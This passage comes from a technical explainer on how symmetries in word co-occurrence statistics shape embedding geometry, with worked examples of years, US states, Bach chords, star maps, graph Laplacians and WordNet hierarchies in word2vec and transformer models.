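The proof for the ring does not work for years. The row for 1700 has neighbours on one side only, so it is not a shifted copy of the row for 1850, and the pairing of earlier and later words fails near the ends. Proposition 3 covers this case for an exponential kernel, in the limit of closely spaced words, with the line of years scaled to run from −1 to 1.

Away from the ends, the eigenvectors are still waves, and what happens at the ends determines which waves are possible. An eigenvector's value at any point is proportional to a weighted sum of its values everywhere, with the kernel as the weights. Close to the end of the line, nearly all the other words lie on one side. A small step towards the end takes you further from all of them by the same amount, and an exponential kernel shrinks all of their weights by the same proportion. The sum therefore falls at the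 rate 1/σ, and the wave has to do so too:

slope at the end = −(value at the end)/σ

A sine wave sin(κx) meets this condition only if tan κ = −σκ. For cosine waves, subtracting the average changes the condition to tan κ = κ/(1 + σ(1 + σ)κ²). Each equation has its own solutions, which generally don't correspond to whole numbers of cycles. The forum post *Semantic phonons*, which applies the physics of vibrating crystals to embeddings, identifies the rule for the slope as a *Robin boundary condition*, which is intermediate between a pinned end and a freely moving one.

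When σ = 1, the association falls by a factor of e over half the line. The first four components then complete 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles from one end of the line to the other, and they account for about 45%, 20%, 9% and 6% of the variance. The first rises along most of the line and turns back slightly near the ends, so it is nearly a timeline. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, these two form a horseshoe, which is an open curve. The third moves the curve above and below the plane of the horseshoe. Modell and colleagues' curve of twentieth-century years in GPT-2-small has this general form.

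Unlike on the ring, each wave has its own eigenvalue, so the components have a fixed order and cannot be rotated into one another.

### The match with real embeddings

To test the predictions, Karkada and colleagues measured M* for the months and the years from 1700 to 2020 in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They fitted an exponential kernel to each set of measurements and calculated the shapes it implies, without adjusting those shapes to match the embeddings.

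They first compared these shapes with static embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months lay on a circle and the years on an open curve. Pairs of components for the years followed the predicted Lissajous curves, apart from some local kinks at the two world wars. Because they computed these embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M*, the agreement shows that the symmetry and the kernel describe Wikipedia well, but it gives little evidence about training. The evidence about training comes from the earlier comparison with trained word2vec models.

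Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, is a harder test because the theory does not describe transformers. Karkada and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months again formed a circle in calendar order, and the years formed an open curve. The Gram matrix for the years also had a pattern that the theory does not predict. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues made most of these comparisons with plots, which are stronger evidence for the predicted shapes than for the exact amplitudes.

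*Semantic phonons* reports an informal replication with months, weekdays and compass points. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, all three formed recognisable circles in largely the right order. Static GloVe vectors did worse. The compass points were roughly circular, but the months formed a loose arc with most of their order lost, and the weekdays were not really circular. The post attributes this to GloVe fitting 400,000 words into 300 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires. This is plausible, but Karkada and colleagues obtained circles at moderate dimension, even without the months' co-occurrences, which suggests that a shortage of dimensions need not destroy the ring. The search also favoured circles, because for each concept it selected the best-fitting pair of components and, in Gemma, the best-fitting layer.

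### The map of the United States

The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, and no formula gives the eigenvectors in this case. Karkada and colleagues therefore computed them numerically from an artificial co-occurrence table, in which the score of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The score is 10 × e^(−distance/20), with distance in degrees and adjusted because a degree of longitude is shorter than a degree of latitude. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye and report that other values give similar patterns.

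The strongest modes of this table change slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in the leading components of three kinds of vectors for the states: static embeddings from Wikipedia, vectors from the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma they left out the first component, which mainly separated names that take two tokens, such as "New York", from those that take one. The Gram matrices also contain other signals, but geography dominates.

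The static embeddings matched the geography better when they had fewer dimensions. Proposition 1 assumes that the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so it cannot explain this result.

Edges also bend the representation of maps, as they do for years. Karkada and colleagues calculated the embeddings for square grids of words with an exponential kernel. The middle of the grid kept its shape while the borders were distorted, and on a fine 31 by 31 grid, cross-sections of the embedded sheet had the same horseshoe shape as the line of years.

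## Spheres and the circle of fifths: symmetry under other groups

Shifting every month by the same number of steps is one rearrangement that can leave the scores in M* unchanged. Others include moving a chord up the keyboard, turning it upside down, and rotating a globe of the sky about any axis. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane generalize the result for months to cover these cases. They prove that the rearrangements that preserve the scores determine which patterns the word vectors can contain.

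### Groups and their matrices

A *group* is a set of moves that includes doing nothing. Doing one move after another must give a move in the set, and every move must be undone by some move in the set. The twelve shifts of the calendar, by 0 to 11 months, form a group. So do the three rotations (by 0, 120 and 240 degrees) and three reflections that return an equilateral triangle to its own outline. The rotations of a globe form a group with infinitely many members. Two calendar shifts give the same result in either order, but rotating a triangle and then reflecting it usually gives a different result from reflecting it first.

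A group *acts* on a family of words when each move sends every word in the family to a word in the family. The shift by three months sends January to April and November to February. Storan and colleagues assume that for any two words x and y and every move g,

M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y)

where g·x is the word to which g sends x. If the moves are calendar shifts, this is the translation symmetry of the months.

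One can describe a group by assigning a matrix to each move, so that multiplying the matrices of two moves gives the matrix of the combined move. For the triangle, assigning the number 1 to every move works, although it doesn't distinguish between them. Assigning 1 to the rotations and −1 to the reflections also works, because two reflections in a row make a rotation and (−1) × (−1) = 1. The 2 × 2 matrices that carry out the moves on a plane work too. These three assignments are the triangle's *irreducible representations*, or *irreps*. None of them splits into smaller ones, and every other assignment is a combination of them. Together their matrices have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries, which equals the number of moves, as it does for every finite group. Each entry takes one value per move, so the irreps supply six lists of six numbers.

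### From matrices to word vectors

Theorem 4.1 applies to families in which exactly one move leads from any word to any other, such as the months. After choosing a starting word, one can label each word with the move that leads to it, and the choice of starting word doesn't affect the result. The theorem states that, in suitable coordinates, every coordinate of the word vectors is a matrix entry of an irrep times a constant:

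coordinate of word g = √(λd/n) × (one entry of the matrix for g)

Here n is the number of words, d is the number of rows in the matrix, and λ is an eigenvalue of M*.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for months. Write ρ(g) for the matrix of move g, take some vector u, and give word g the value ρ(g)u. Multiplying by the table adds up the values of all the words h, weighted by their scores with g. Because of the symmetry, the score depends only on the move k for which h = gk, so we can call it C(k). The sum for word g is then

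Σ C(k) ρ(gk) u = ρ(g) × [Σ C(k) ρ(k)] u

since the matrix of a combined move is the product of the two matrices. The matrix in square brackets is the same for every word. If u is one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ, the sum equals λρ(g)u, so the values are eigenvectors of the table.

If six words had the symmetry of the triangle, and the eigenvector u for the 2 × 2 irrep pointed at an angle φ, the three words labelled by rotations would lie on a circle at φ, φ + 120° and φ + 240°, and the three labelled by reflections at −φ, −φ + 120° and −φ + 240°. They would form two triangles of equal size, one turned by 2φ relative to the other. The triangles and their equal size follow from the symmetry, but that size and the angle between them depend on the corpus through the scores C(k).

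In general, the symmetry group determines which shapes are possible, and the eigenvalues, which depend on the corpus, set each shape's size and its rank among the principal components. Two corpora with the same symmetry can therefore have different leading components.

The circle of months is the simplest case. Calendar shifts can be done in any order, and a group with this property has only 1 × 1 irreps, if one allows complex numbers. For the months, the "matrix" for a shift by m months is e^(2πikm/12), whose real and imaginary parts are cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12). The irreps for k and −k have the same eigenvalue and together give the circle with k cycles per year, as Karkada and colleagues had found. For the months in text8, the extract from Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues replaced each score with the average for its interval, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in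 the table. The first four components of the embeddings matched the predicted circles with an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 after shuffling the names of the months. (The cosine is 1 when a predicted and an actual vector point the same way.)

### Chords in Bach

Western music divides the octave into twelve steps called semitones. A *triad* is a chord of three notes. A major triad has a root and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, and a minor triad has 3 and 7 instead. With twelve possible roots, there are 24 major and minor triads. *Transposition* moves all the notes of a chord up by the same number of semitones. *Inversion* here means counting the same intervals downwards. Inverting C major gives the notes 0, 4 and 7 semitones below C, which are C, A flat and F, or F minor. The twelve transpositions and the twelve combinations of an inversion with a transposition form a group of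 24 moves, with the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon. For any two of these triads, exactly one move takes the first to the second, so Theorem 4.1 applies.

Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 chorales by J. S. Bach and counted pairs of chords within three places of each other to build M*, a table with 300 independent entries for the 24 triads. To test a symmetry, they grouped the pairs of triads that should have equal scores, replaced each score with its group's average, and measured how much of the variation in M* remained.

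| Assumed symmetry | Independent numbers left | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One ring of 24, majors and minors evenly interleaved | 13 | 0.699 |
| One ring of 12, each minor on top of its relative major | 7 | 0.632 |
| The PLR group, built from moves that change one note of a triad | 19 | 0.442 |
| Transposition and inversion, with equal scores for moves of the same type | 9 | 0.435 |

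They also relabelled the chords at random 2,000 times, and none of the relabellings came close to 0.822. The PLR group is the fairest comparison because it leaves the same number of independent numbers, and it scores much worse. Adding inversion to transposition can only lower the score, and it does so by less than 0.01, but inversion adds only a weak constraint. Under transposition alone, seven of the 26 numbers describe pairs of major triads, seven describe pairs of minor triads and twelve describe mixed pairs. Inversion only requires the two sets of seven to be equal. For Bach, then, the small drop shows only that two minor triads go together about as strongly as two major triads the same distance apart.

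The last row of the table shows why the theorem uses moves rather than distances. The closest equivalent of distance for chords is the geometric type of the move between them, so a theory based on distance would give all moves of the same type the same score. C major would then be as strongly associated with E flat minor, which shares no notes with the C major scale, as with A minor, whose notes all belong to it. The general theorem allows these scores to differ.

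The group's 2 × 2 irreps, numbered 1 to 5, each place the majors on one circle and the minors on another circle of the same size in the same plane. In irrep number 5, each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees, so seven semitones turn it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords seven semitones apart are therefore neighbours on the circle, which runs C, G, D, A and so on through all twelve roots. An interval of seven semitones is a *fifth*, and musicians have long used this *circle of fifths* to show which keys are closely related. Irrep number 1 arranges the chords by semitones, with C next to C sharp, and is equally compatible with the group's symmetry. The circle of fifths comes first in Bach's chorales because chords a fifth apart occur together far more often there than chords a semitone apart.

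The leading plane of the Bach embeddings lies 96% within irrep number 5, compared with 17% for a random plane. The predicted positions match the actual ones with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord, against 0.40 for random relabellings. The match falls to 0.94 in the second plane and 0.80 in the third. Storan and colleagues estimated the scores C(k) from the same table that they compared with the prediction, so these cosines mainly measure how close the chorales come to exact symmetry. In a harder test, they fitted the symmetric table to some chorales and predicted the embeddings for others. The symmetric table reached a cosine of 0.89 with 12 chorales, while the raw table needed about 50 to do as well. With all the training data, the raw table was slightly better. Changing the width of the window hardly affected the angles between the chords but did change the eigenvalues, as expected if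 the group determines the shapes and the corpus determines their sizes.

### Making the symmetry exact

Researchers saw the circle of fifths in networks before anyone derived it. Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *JamBot*, trained a recurrent network to predict chord progressions in songs in their original keys, and were surprised to find that its chord vectors formed the circle. They trained their music generator separately, on songs shifted to the key of C, which destroys transposition symmetry because C major becomes the home chord of every major-key song. Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021), in *Chord Embeddings*, found the same circle for major, minor and two kinds of seventh chords in a collection of popular songs. They also found departures from the symmetry. Triads that share two notes, like C major and A minor, were usually close together, but the equivalent pairs A flat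 major with F minor and D flat major with B flat minor were further apart.

Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, tested what happens when the symmetry is exact. They trained skip-gram models, a form of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours, on chords from Beethoven's piano sonatas and from Beatles songs. For each collection, they compared the original music with a version containing every passage in all twelve keys. Adding the transposed passages is roughly equivalent to Storan and colleagues' averaging of the table, but it imposes only transposition symmetry.

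Transposing the music made the circle cleaner. In Beethoven, the correlation between chord distances and distances on an ideal circle of fifths rose from 0.74 to 0.87 for major triads and from 0.79 to 0.96 for minor ones. The mismatch between the chord vectors and their transposed copies fell from 0.46 to 0.07, though Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues note that this fall partly follows from how the data were constructed. The original music already gave most of the circle, but the minor triads in the Beatles songs were noticeably out of order. Shuffling the chords within each passage of the transposed Beethoven preserved the order of the circle, while shuffling them across the whole collection destroyed most of the structure. The circle therefore depends much more on which chords share a passage than on their sequence, which fits an explanation based on co-occurrence.

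ChordBERT, a small transformer (4.7 million parameters) that learns to fill in missing chords, arranges chords in the same way. Storan and colleagues averaged its third-layer vectors for each triad over the chorales and used the Gram matrix in place of M*. They found the same two circles, with a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. They chose the third layer because irrep number 5 was strong there, so the result doesn't show how common the shape is across layers.

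### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used the names of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then fitted a linear probe from the first eight principal components to the objects' positions on a sphere, and tested it by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the models, the best layers reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees. Constellations are usually 10 to 15 degrees in radius, so the map is accurate to about a constellation's width.

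Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested two alternatives to a sphere. The first was a flat map of the two coordinates, like longitude and latitude, that astronomers use to record positions. Such a map would have a seam where the longitude jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, with neighbouring stars at opposite edges. They compared the distances between the objects' vectors with those implied by a sphere and by a flat map, and found no trace of a seam. The second alternative was a three-dimensional map of space. In the models, an object's distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relation to its distance from Earth, and depended mostly on whether it was a star or a constellation. They also asked whether Karkada and colleagues' theory of co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

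Storan and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 gives the prediction for a sphere. Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply because many rotations take one point to another, since you can follow any of them with a spin about the destination point, which leaves that point in place. The sphere is instead a *homogeneous space*, meaning that its rotations can take any point to any other. If the score of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the embeddings consist of *spherical harmonics*, the sphere's equivalent of sine and cosine waves. There are 2ℓ + 1 harmonics of degree ℓ. The three of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z, which place the objects on an ordinary sphere. The five of degree 2 are quadratic expressions such as xy and x² − y², and change twice as fast across the sky. The variance of each harmonic depends on an average of the kernel over all angles, weighted by a polynomial for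 that degree.

Suppose the association between two objects falls by a factor of e for every radian (57 degrees) between them. By the theorem's formula, the three harmonics of degree 1 together account for 39% of the variance, those of degree 2 for 18%, and those of degree 3 for 11%. A plot of the first three components would show a sphere but leave out most of the variance. A two-component plot of the months also leaves out most of the variance.

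Storan and colleagues checked this in Berdnikov and Liokumovich's released vectors. They averaged each object's vectors over the 25 sentences and, for each model, chose the layer from which the positions were easiest to read. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the first four components were mostly of degree 1 and the next four mostly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. The theory predicts three components of degree 1 and five of degree 2. The extra degree-1 component probably arises because the direction that separates stars from constellations mixes with the sphere. The best three-dimensional slice of the first four components matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects and repeated the search. For degree 2, the cosine was 0.73, compared with 0.17.

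Five of the seven models had this structure, to varying extents. In Llama 3.3 and the smaller Qwen3 model, a component of degree 2 came before the last one of degree 1, and degree 3 appeared among the leading components of only three of the five. Mixtral was borderline, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had almost none of the structure. Yet gpt-oss-120b can give the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree, so a model doesn't need this sphere to locate stars accurately.

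Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation is "not a sphere" but spherical harmonics. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a surface with harmonics of higher degree is still a sphere, with ripples in additional dimensions, just as the Pringle of months is still a ring.

### How far the theorems reach

The sky only roughly satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 4.2. Rotating it by ten degrees moves most stars to places where there is no star, so rotation doesn't map each word to another word. The remaining assumption is that scores depend only on angular separation, and for a finite set of objects this makes the harmonics only approximate eigenvectors. The objects are also unevenly spread, so Storan and colleagues gave less weight to those in crowded regions. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects accounts for 49% of the variation in their inner products.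 Across the five models with clear harmonics, the figure ranges from 40% to 58%. The remaining variation includes the difference between stars and constellations, and probably much other information about each object.

A larger gap lies between word vectors and activations, because nobody has proved the theorems for a transformer. In the tests on ChordBERT and the large language models, the Gram matrix of the activations takes the place of M*. If that matrix depends only on the angle between objects, its eigenvectors must be close to spherical harmonics, whatever made the matrix that way. Finding the harmonics therefore confirms that the models' geometry is symmetric, but not that word statistics are the reason. The evidence for word statistics is a weaker version of the sphere, with a cosine of 0.55, that Storan and colleagues found in the co-occurrence counts of four old star guides.

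The sphere also depends on the sentence, and it almost vanished from the first eight components when Berdnikov and Liokumovich used sentences like "the temperature of X is". A co-occurrence table can't explain this change because it gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The proximity sentences end just before the model would name a neighbour of X, and objects close together in the sky share many neighbours. Their vectors might be similar because the model is about to give similar answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open whether the directions of the sphere correspond to words the model could produce next.

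## Geometry predicted from graphs of related concepts

The theorems about months, chords and stars assume that some set of moves can take any word to any other without changing the scores. Many families of concepts have no such moves. For example, one kind of animal has two subtypes and another has fifty, and some towns have more neighbours than others. For these families, one can draw a *graph*, with a *node* for each concept and a link between related ones, then find the patterns that change least between linked nodes and use them as coordinates.

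### The smoothest patterns on a graph

Give each node i a number x_i. The *energy* of the list of numbers is

energy = the sum, over all links, of (x_i − x_j)²

The energy of a list x, which gives each node i a number x_i, is small when linked nodes have similar numbers. We can compute it from the *graph Laplacian* L = D − A. The *adjacency matrix* A has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and D has each node's number of links on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The energy equals xᵀLx, the sum over nodes of x_i times the i-th entry of Lx.

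A list with the same number everywhere has zero energy but doesn't distinguish the nodes. Among lists that sum to zero and whose squares add up to 1, the one with the least energy is the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the *Fiedler vector*. Its energy equals its eigenvalue. Each later eigenvector has the least energy among such lists at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting the nodes with the first two eigenvectors after the constant one as horizontal and vertical coordinates makes the links as short as these constraints allow. This method works for any connected graph, symmetric or not.

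The graph of months links each month to the ones before and after it. Multiplying a wave v by the Laplacian L gives 2v(n) − v(n − 1) − v(n + 1) for month n. The trigonometric identity from the proof for months turns this into (2 − 2cos(30k°)) × v(n), so the sines and cosines are again eigenvectors. The table compares their Laplacian eigenvalues with those of the adjacency matrix and of the co-occurrence kernel that halves with each step, summed over every route around the ring.

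| Cycles per year (k) | Laplacian | Adjacency | Halving kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3.73 | −1.73 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 0.33 |

The order is reversed because low energy corresponds to strong association. The last column equals 3/(1 + 2μ), where μ is the eigenvalue of the Laplacian L, so the co-occurrence table is three times the inverse of I + 2L, where I is the identity matrix. Inverting a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal. Saxe and colleagues used this kind of inversion to derive the similarities between their items from a graph, which is why their ring gave the same waves.

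### Where the graph and the word statistics part

The Laplacian and the adjacency matrix have the same eigenvectors on the ring because every month has two links, so L = 2I − A. Their eigenvectors differ when some nodes have more links than others. For three towns along a road, each linked to the next, the Laplacian's eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), and the adjacency matrix's are (1, √2, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −√2, 1). Only (1, 0, −1), which puts the towns in order, appears in both. Its eigenvalue in the adjacency matrix is 0, so vectors that factorize that matrix would lose it. If the score between two towns instead halves with each step between them, the eigenvalue is 0.75 and the pattern is the second strongest.

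On a long line, the Laplacian's patterns level off at the ends and complete 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 cycles. That is slightly fewer than the waves an exponential kernel gives for years. Both sets give a horseshoe, but the ends differ slightly.

The predicted shape also depends on which concepts the graph links. If writers often contrasted opposite seasons, a graph that links only neighbouring months would predict the wrong leading shape. The graph is a hypothesis about which words occur together, so it needs to be checked against the text.

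### Models that memorize a graph

Text provides information about distant pairs of concepts as well as near ones, since January sometimes appears near April. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) removed the distant pairs by training small networks only on the links of a graph, with one node as the input and a neighbouring node as the target. The nodes were arbitrary tokens. On rings, grids and other small graphs, the embeddings still formed the overall shape of the graph. This happened in transformers, in Mamba (a sequence model without attention) and in a simple three-layer network.

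The networks could have stored the links as a lookup table between unrelated embeddings, since the same networks fitted the data this way when Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values. When the networks were wide enough, a lookup table formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement needed about 100. For sparse graphs such as a ring, the lookup table is also at most twice as complex as the geometric arrangement. The usual reasons for a network to prefer structure over rote storage therefore do not explain why these networks learned the geometric arrangement, and the team leaves the question open.

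They learned more from a simpler model in which each node has one embedding and the score of a next node is the inner product of two embeddings. Trained with the loss that language models use, and given 100 dimensions for graphs with far fewer nodes, the model kept only the Fiedler vector and a few of the next-smoothest patterns. The ring ended up in just two dimensions. In the word2vec theory, by contrast, vectors with enough dimensions keep every positive mode, and the ring of months has ripples. A flat circle can therefore come from the loss as well as from a shortage of dimensions. They attribute this to the smoother patterns no longer receiving updates as the rougher ones fade, but they have only a partial proof.

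The transformers' embeddings resembled these patterns less closely, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformers mix the geometry with some lookup. The comparison is based mostly on plots and tables of similarities.

In a harder test, the graph consisted of many separate chains leaving one root, with up to 50,000 nodes. The model trained on every link in both directions and had to name the first node on the path from the root to a given end point, up to ten steps away. After training on this task for 75% of the chains, it reached up to 100% accuracy on the rest. It could do this because the embedding of each chain's end lies closer to that of its own first node than to those of other chains' first nodes. The same clustering appeared when the model trained on links alone, so the path task did not cause it.

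Some of the embeddings zigzagged, with linked nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. The zigzag directions correspond to negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, like the alternating pattern in the last row of the table for the ring. A model that uses only positive modes gives every node a high score for following itself, which never happens in the data. A negative mode corrects this if the network has separate input and output vectors or an intermediate layer. Adding links from each node to itself usually removed the zigzags. A model could therefore learn which months are neighbours and still not show a clean circle in its leading components.

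All these graphs were artificial and the transformers were small to medium-sized, so the experiments don't show that large models memorize facts from text this way.

### Shortest paths

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Each prompt contained a different graph, given as a list of links in random order with random labels, followed by a start and a destination. On graphs that had not appeared in training, the model chose correctly 99.42% of the time.

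The *line graph* has one node for each link of the original graph and joins two nodes if their links share an endpoint. After the first layer, the marker token that follows each link in the prompt carries a vector for that link. Cohen and colleagues measured the distances between these vectors along their first four principal components and compared them with the distances in the four smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian, normalized so that well-connected nodes do not dominate. In the model with four attention heads, the correlation was 0.92. With eight heads the match was weaker, and the best agreement needed 20 components. The team averaged over 100 relabellings of each graph and chose the number of components that matched best, both of which make the match look closer.

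They then wrote a path-finding program that uses only the Laplacian patterns. At each step, it takes the link from the current node that is closest to any link at the destination. It was right 99.32% of the time. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for about 80% of graphs. For the rest, the team used as many patterns as each graph needed, so the score is probably higher than it would be with a number fixed in advance.

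The line graph also led to a correct prediction about how many dimensions the model needs. A graph of ten nodes has up to 45 links, so a model that represents the full Laplacian should need more than 45 dimensions. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task, while models with 32 failed unless the graphs had 25 links or fewer. Apart from this result, the evidence that the trained model follows the same steps as the program is correlational.

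### Trees and hierarchies

Rings, lines and grids give smooth shapes. Many concepts form a tree instead, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. WordNet, a database of English words, records these "is a" relations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how strongly nouns at different distances on the WordNet tree go together in English Wikipedia. On average, the score in M* is close to

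1.967 × e^(−1.235 × number of links between the words)

so each extra link leaves about 29% of the association. It is 0.57 between a word and its parent and 0.17 between siblings. Individual pairs scatter around these averages.

Their example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Applying the formula to every pair gives these modes:

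| Pattern | Co-occurrence eigenvalue | Laplacian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 | 0 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 | 0.27 |
| "Flower" against "tree" | 1.80 | 1 |
| "Bird" against "fish" | 1.80 | 1 |
| General words against specific ones | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| "Plant" and its subtypes with opposite signs, reversed for "animal" | 1.20 | 3.73 |
| Signs alternating from level to level | 1.06 | 4.41 |

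The Laplacian gives the same splits in the same order, but the values within the patterns differ because the nodes have different numbers of links.

The splits follow from a limited symmetry of the tree, since swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged. Suppose a list of values is positive on one branch, equally negative on the other and zero elsewhere, with the same value for all words at the same level of a branch. When the list is multiplied by the table, a word outside the two branches keeps the value zero, because it is equally far from both and their contributions cancel. Words inside the branches keep their opposite signs. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each either varies only with level or describes the split below a single word. Nava and Wyart liken the splits to *Haar wavelets*, step functions that are positive on one half of an interval,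 negative on the other and zero elsewhere.

Broad splits are stronger than fine ones whenever association falls with distance. This is because the table of interactions for a split with more levels below it contains the table for a split with fewer levels as its upper-left corner, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric table is never smaller than that of such a corner. These results are exact if all the words at one level have the same number of children. Real hierarchies such as WordNet are irregular, so the results hold only approximately for them.

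The mode that separates plants from animals gives "plant" a value of 0.74 and "flower" and "tree" 0.64 each. "Animal", "bird" and "fish" have the corresponding negative values, and "organism" is at zero. No sequence of words leads gradually from one side to the other, the way February through June lead from January to July. Adding more species creates smaller clusters inside the existing ones and does not fill the gap between plants and animals. The graph therefore predicts whether a smooth manifold will appear. A chain gives an open curve, a ring gives a loop, and a grid gives a sheet, but a branching tree gives nested clusters.

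Saxe and colleagues studied a network that learned such splits in the same order, separating animals from plants before separating the canary from the salmon. Their network needed lists of properties as input, whereas Nava and Wyart start from running text.

### Testing the tree prediction

Nava and Wyart drew complete binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each top word, excluding words with ambiguous meanings. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the space spanned by the k strongest predicted patterns and the space spanned by the k strongest patterns in the actual vectors. The overlap is 1 if the spaces are identical and about k/15 if they are unrelated. Comparing whole spaces is necessary because patterns of equal strength, such as the flower–tree and bird–fish splits, can combine in any proportion.

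The first test used static vectors computed from the eigenvectors of M*. For the trees under "organism" and "cognition", the overlap was well above the overlap for shuffled words, and the result held across the 21 top words that had enough descendants. As with the months, this tests the rule about distance but not word2vec's training.

The second test used the *unembedding* vectors of the first-generation Gemma 2B, with which the model scores each candidate for the next token. These vectors were first rescaled so that the whole vocabulary varied equally in every direction. The overlap was again well above the shuffled baseline, and the result held under a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree and under a different formula for the decay. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 top words qualified, and most of them beat the control. The match was much weaker in the middle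 layers of Gemma and of Llama 3.2 1B, so the evidence is strongest for the fixed vectors at a model's output.

### Orthogonal directions as a rival account

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, explain the geometry of hierarchy by treating concept directions as ways to steer a model. Steering from "bird" towards "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing whether the word is an animal. The vector for "bird" should then equal the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that distinguishes birds from other animals. Park and colleagues also argue that the members of a simple category form a *simplex*, the generalization of a triangle to more dimensions. They reported support for both ideas in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 WordNet concepts.

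Nava and Wyart applied the right-angle test to vectors built only from their distance formula. The angles between parents and refinements were close to 90 degrees, as in Gemma, but not exactly 90 even without noise. Their theory also implies that a word's equivalent children form a simplex, because all the contrasts among them have the same eigenvalue and the children therefore lie at equal distances from one another.

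The test for right angles may be too easy to pass. Two forum posts, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, report the same orthogonality practically everywhere, even where no hierarchy exists. In the simplest case, a concept's vector is the average of the vectors of its words. If four unrelated words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, their average has an inner product of 1/4 with each word and with itself. The difference between any of the words and the average is therefore at right angles to the average, so an arbitrary group of words would pass the test. The orthogonality does disappear when a random concept replaces the parent, but only because the word no longer contributes to the average.

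The coarse-to-fine order of the splits is a better test, since it depends on where each word sits in the tree. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organization may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their results support only the weaker claim that word statistics are enough to produce it.

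## Hidden continuous variables behind many words

The theory of translation symmetry explains the circle of months by how often the months occur near one another. But when Karkada and colleagues deleted that information, the circle still appeared. Their explanation is that a month's associations with the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to fix its place in the year. The time of year is what statisticians call a *latent variable*, a quantity that influences the data without being part of it.

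### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues used M* for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. For each pair of months, they replaced the measured co-occurrence probability with the probability expected if the words were independent, which makes the score zero. This changed 144 of the 625 million entries. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table. The months still lay on a circle in calendar order, and their Gram matrix closely resembled the scores that the edit had removed. The researchers left "May" out of the principal component calculation because its use as a verb distorts its position.

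In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues describe the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Editing the table removes less than that, because a sentence like "the ski season runs from December to March" still counts towards each month's association with "ski". Karkada and colleagues also note that Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that word vectors still complete analogies such as king and queen even after the removal of every sentence that contains both words of a pair.

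To see which words supply the missing information, Karkada and colleagues shrank the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero. The months formed a circle in the right order, this time with May included. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months had no clear order.

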